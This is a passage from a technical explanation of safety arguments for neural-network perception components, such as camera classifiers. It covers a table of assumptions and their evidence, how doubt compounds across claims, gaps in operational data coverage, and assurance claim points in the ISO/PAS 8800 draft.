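| The tolerated accident rate is acceptable | Comparison with people or existing systems | They work in easier or harder conditions |
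| The classifier's limit follows from that rate | Fault tree | A shared cause disables several parts |
| All inputs in a cell need the same answer | Distances between labelled examples | Wrong or ambiguous labels |
| The weights of the cells match real use | Operational data | Conditions differ from the data |
| The share of errors in each cell is small | Tests within the cell | Too few tests |

The case makes each assumption visible, and an assessor can challenge them one at a time. It also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims, the chance that all six are true could be as low as

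1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70.

The assessor would need a little over 99% confidence in every claim to be at least 95% confident in the whole argument. More tests can provide that confidence for the last claim, but nobody knows how to calculate confidence in the first, because a hazard study doesn't show how many hazards it missed.

The fifth step, the weights, is probably the weakest in this example. If the operational data leaves out a condition in which the network often fails, more tests in the existing cells would make the estimate more precise without revealing the problem. Dong and colleagues propose to keep monitoring the key quantities in the argument during operation. This would eventually expose a wrong weight, but perhaps only after the network had already missed some hazards.

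The National Academies give reasons why this step is so difficult for cameras and similar sensors. Engineers want to know whether their data covers the conditions of use, but coverage is hard even to define because every image is far from every other in raw pixels. Many projects also use data collected for another purpose.

An annex to the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 offers a way to deal with such weak points. It attaches "assurance claim points" to an example argument, where the supplier has to justify separately why an assumption holds, a conclusion follows or a piece of evidence can be trusted. The claim about the weights would be an obvious place for one. But no standard sets a general rule for how much support such a point needs. One assessor might accept a single winter of weather records from the site as support for the share of foggy days in the operational profile, while another might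 ask for ten years.
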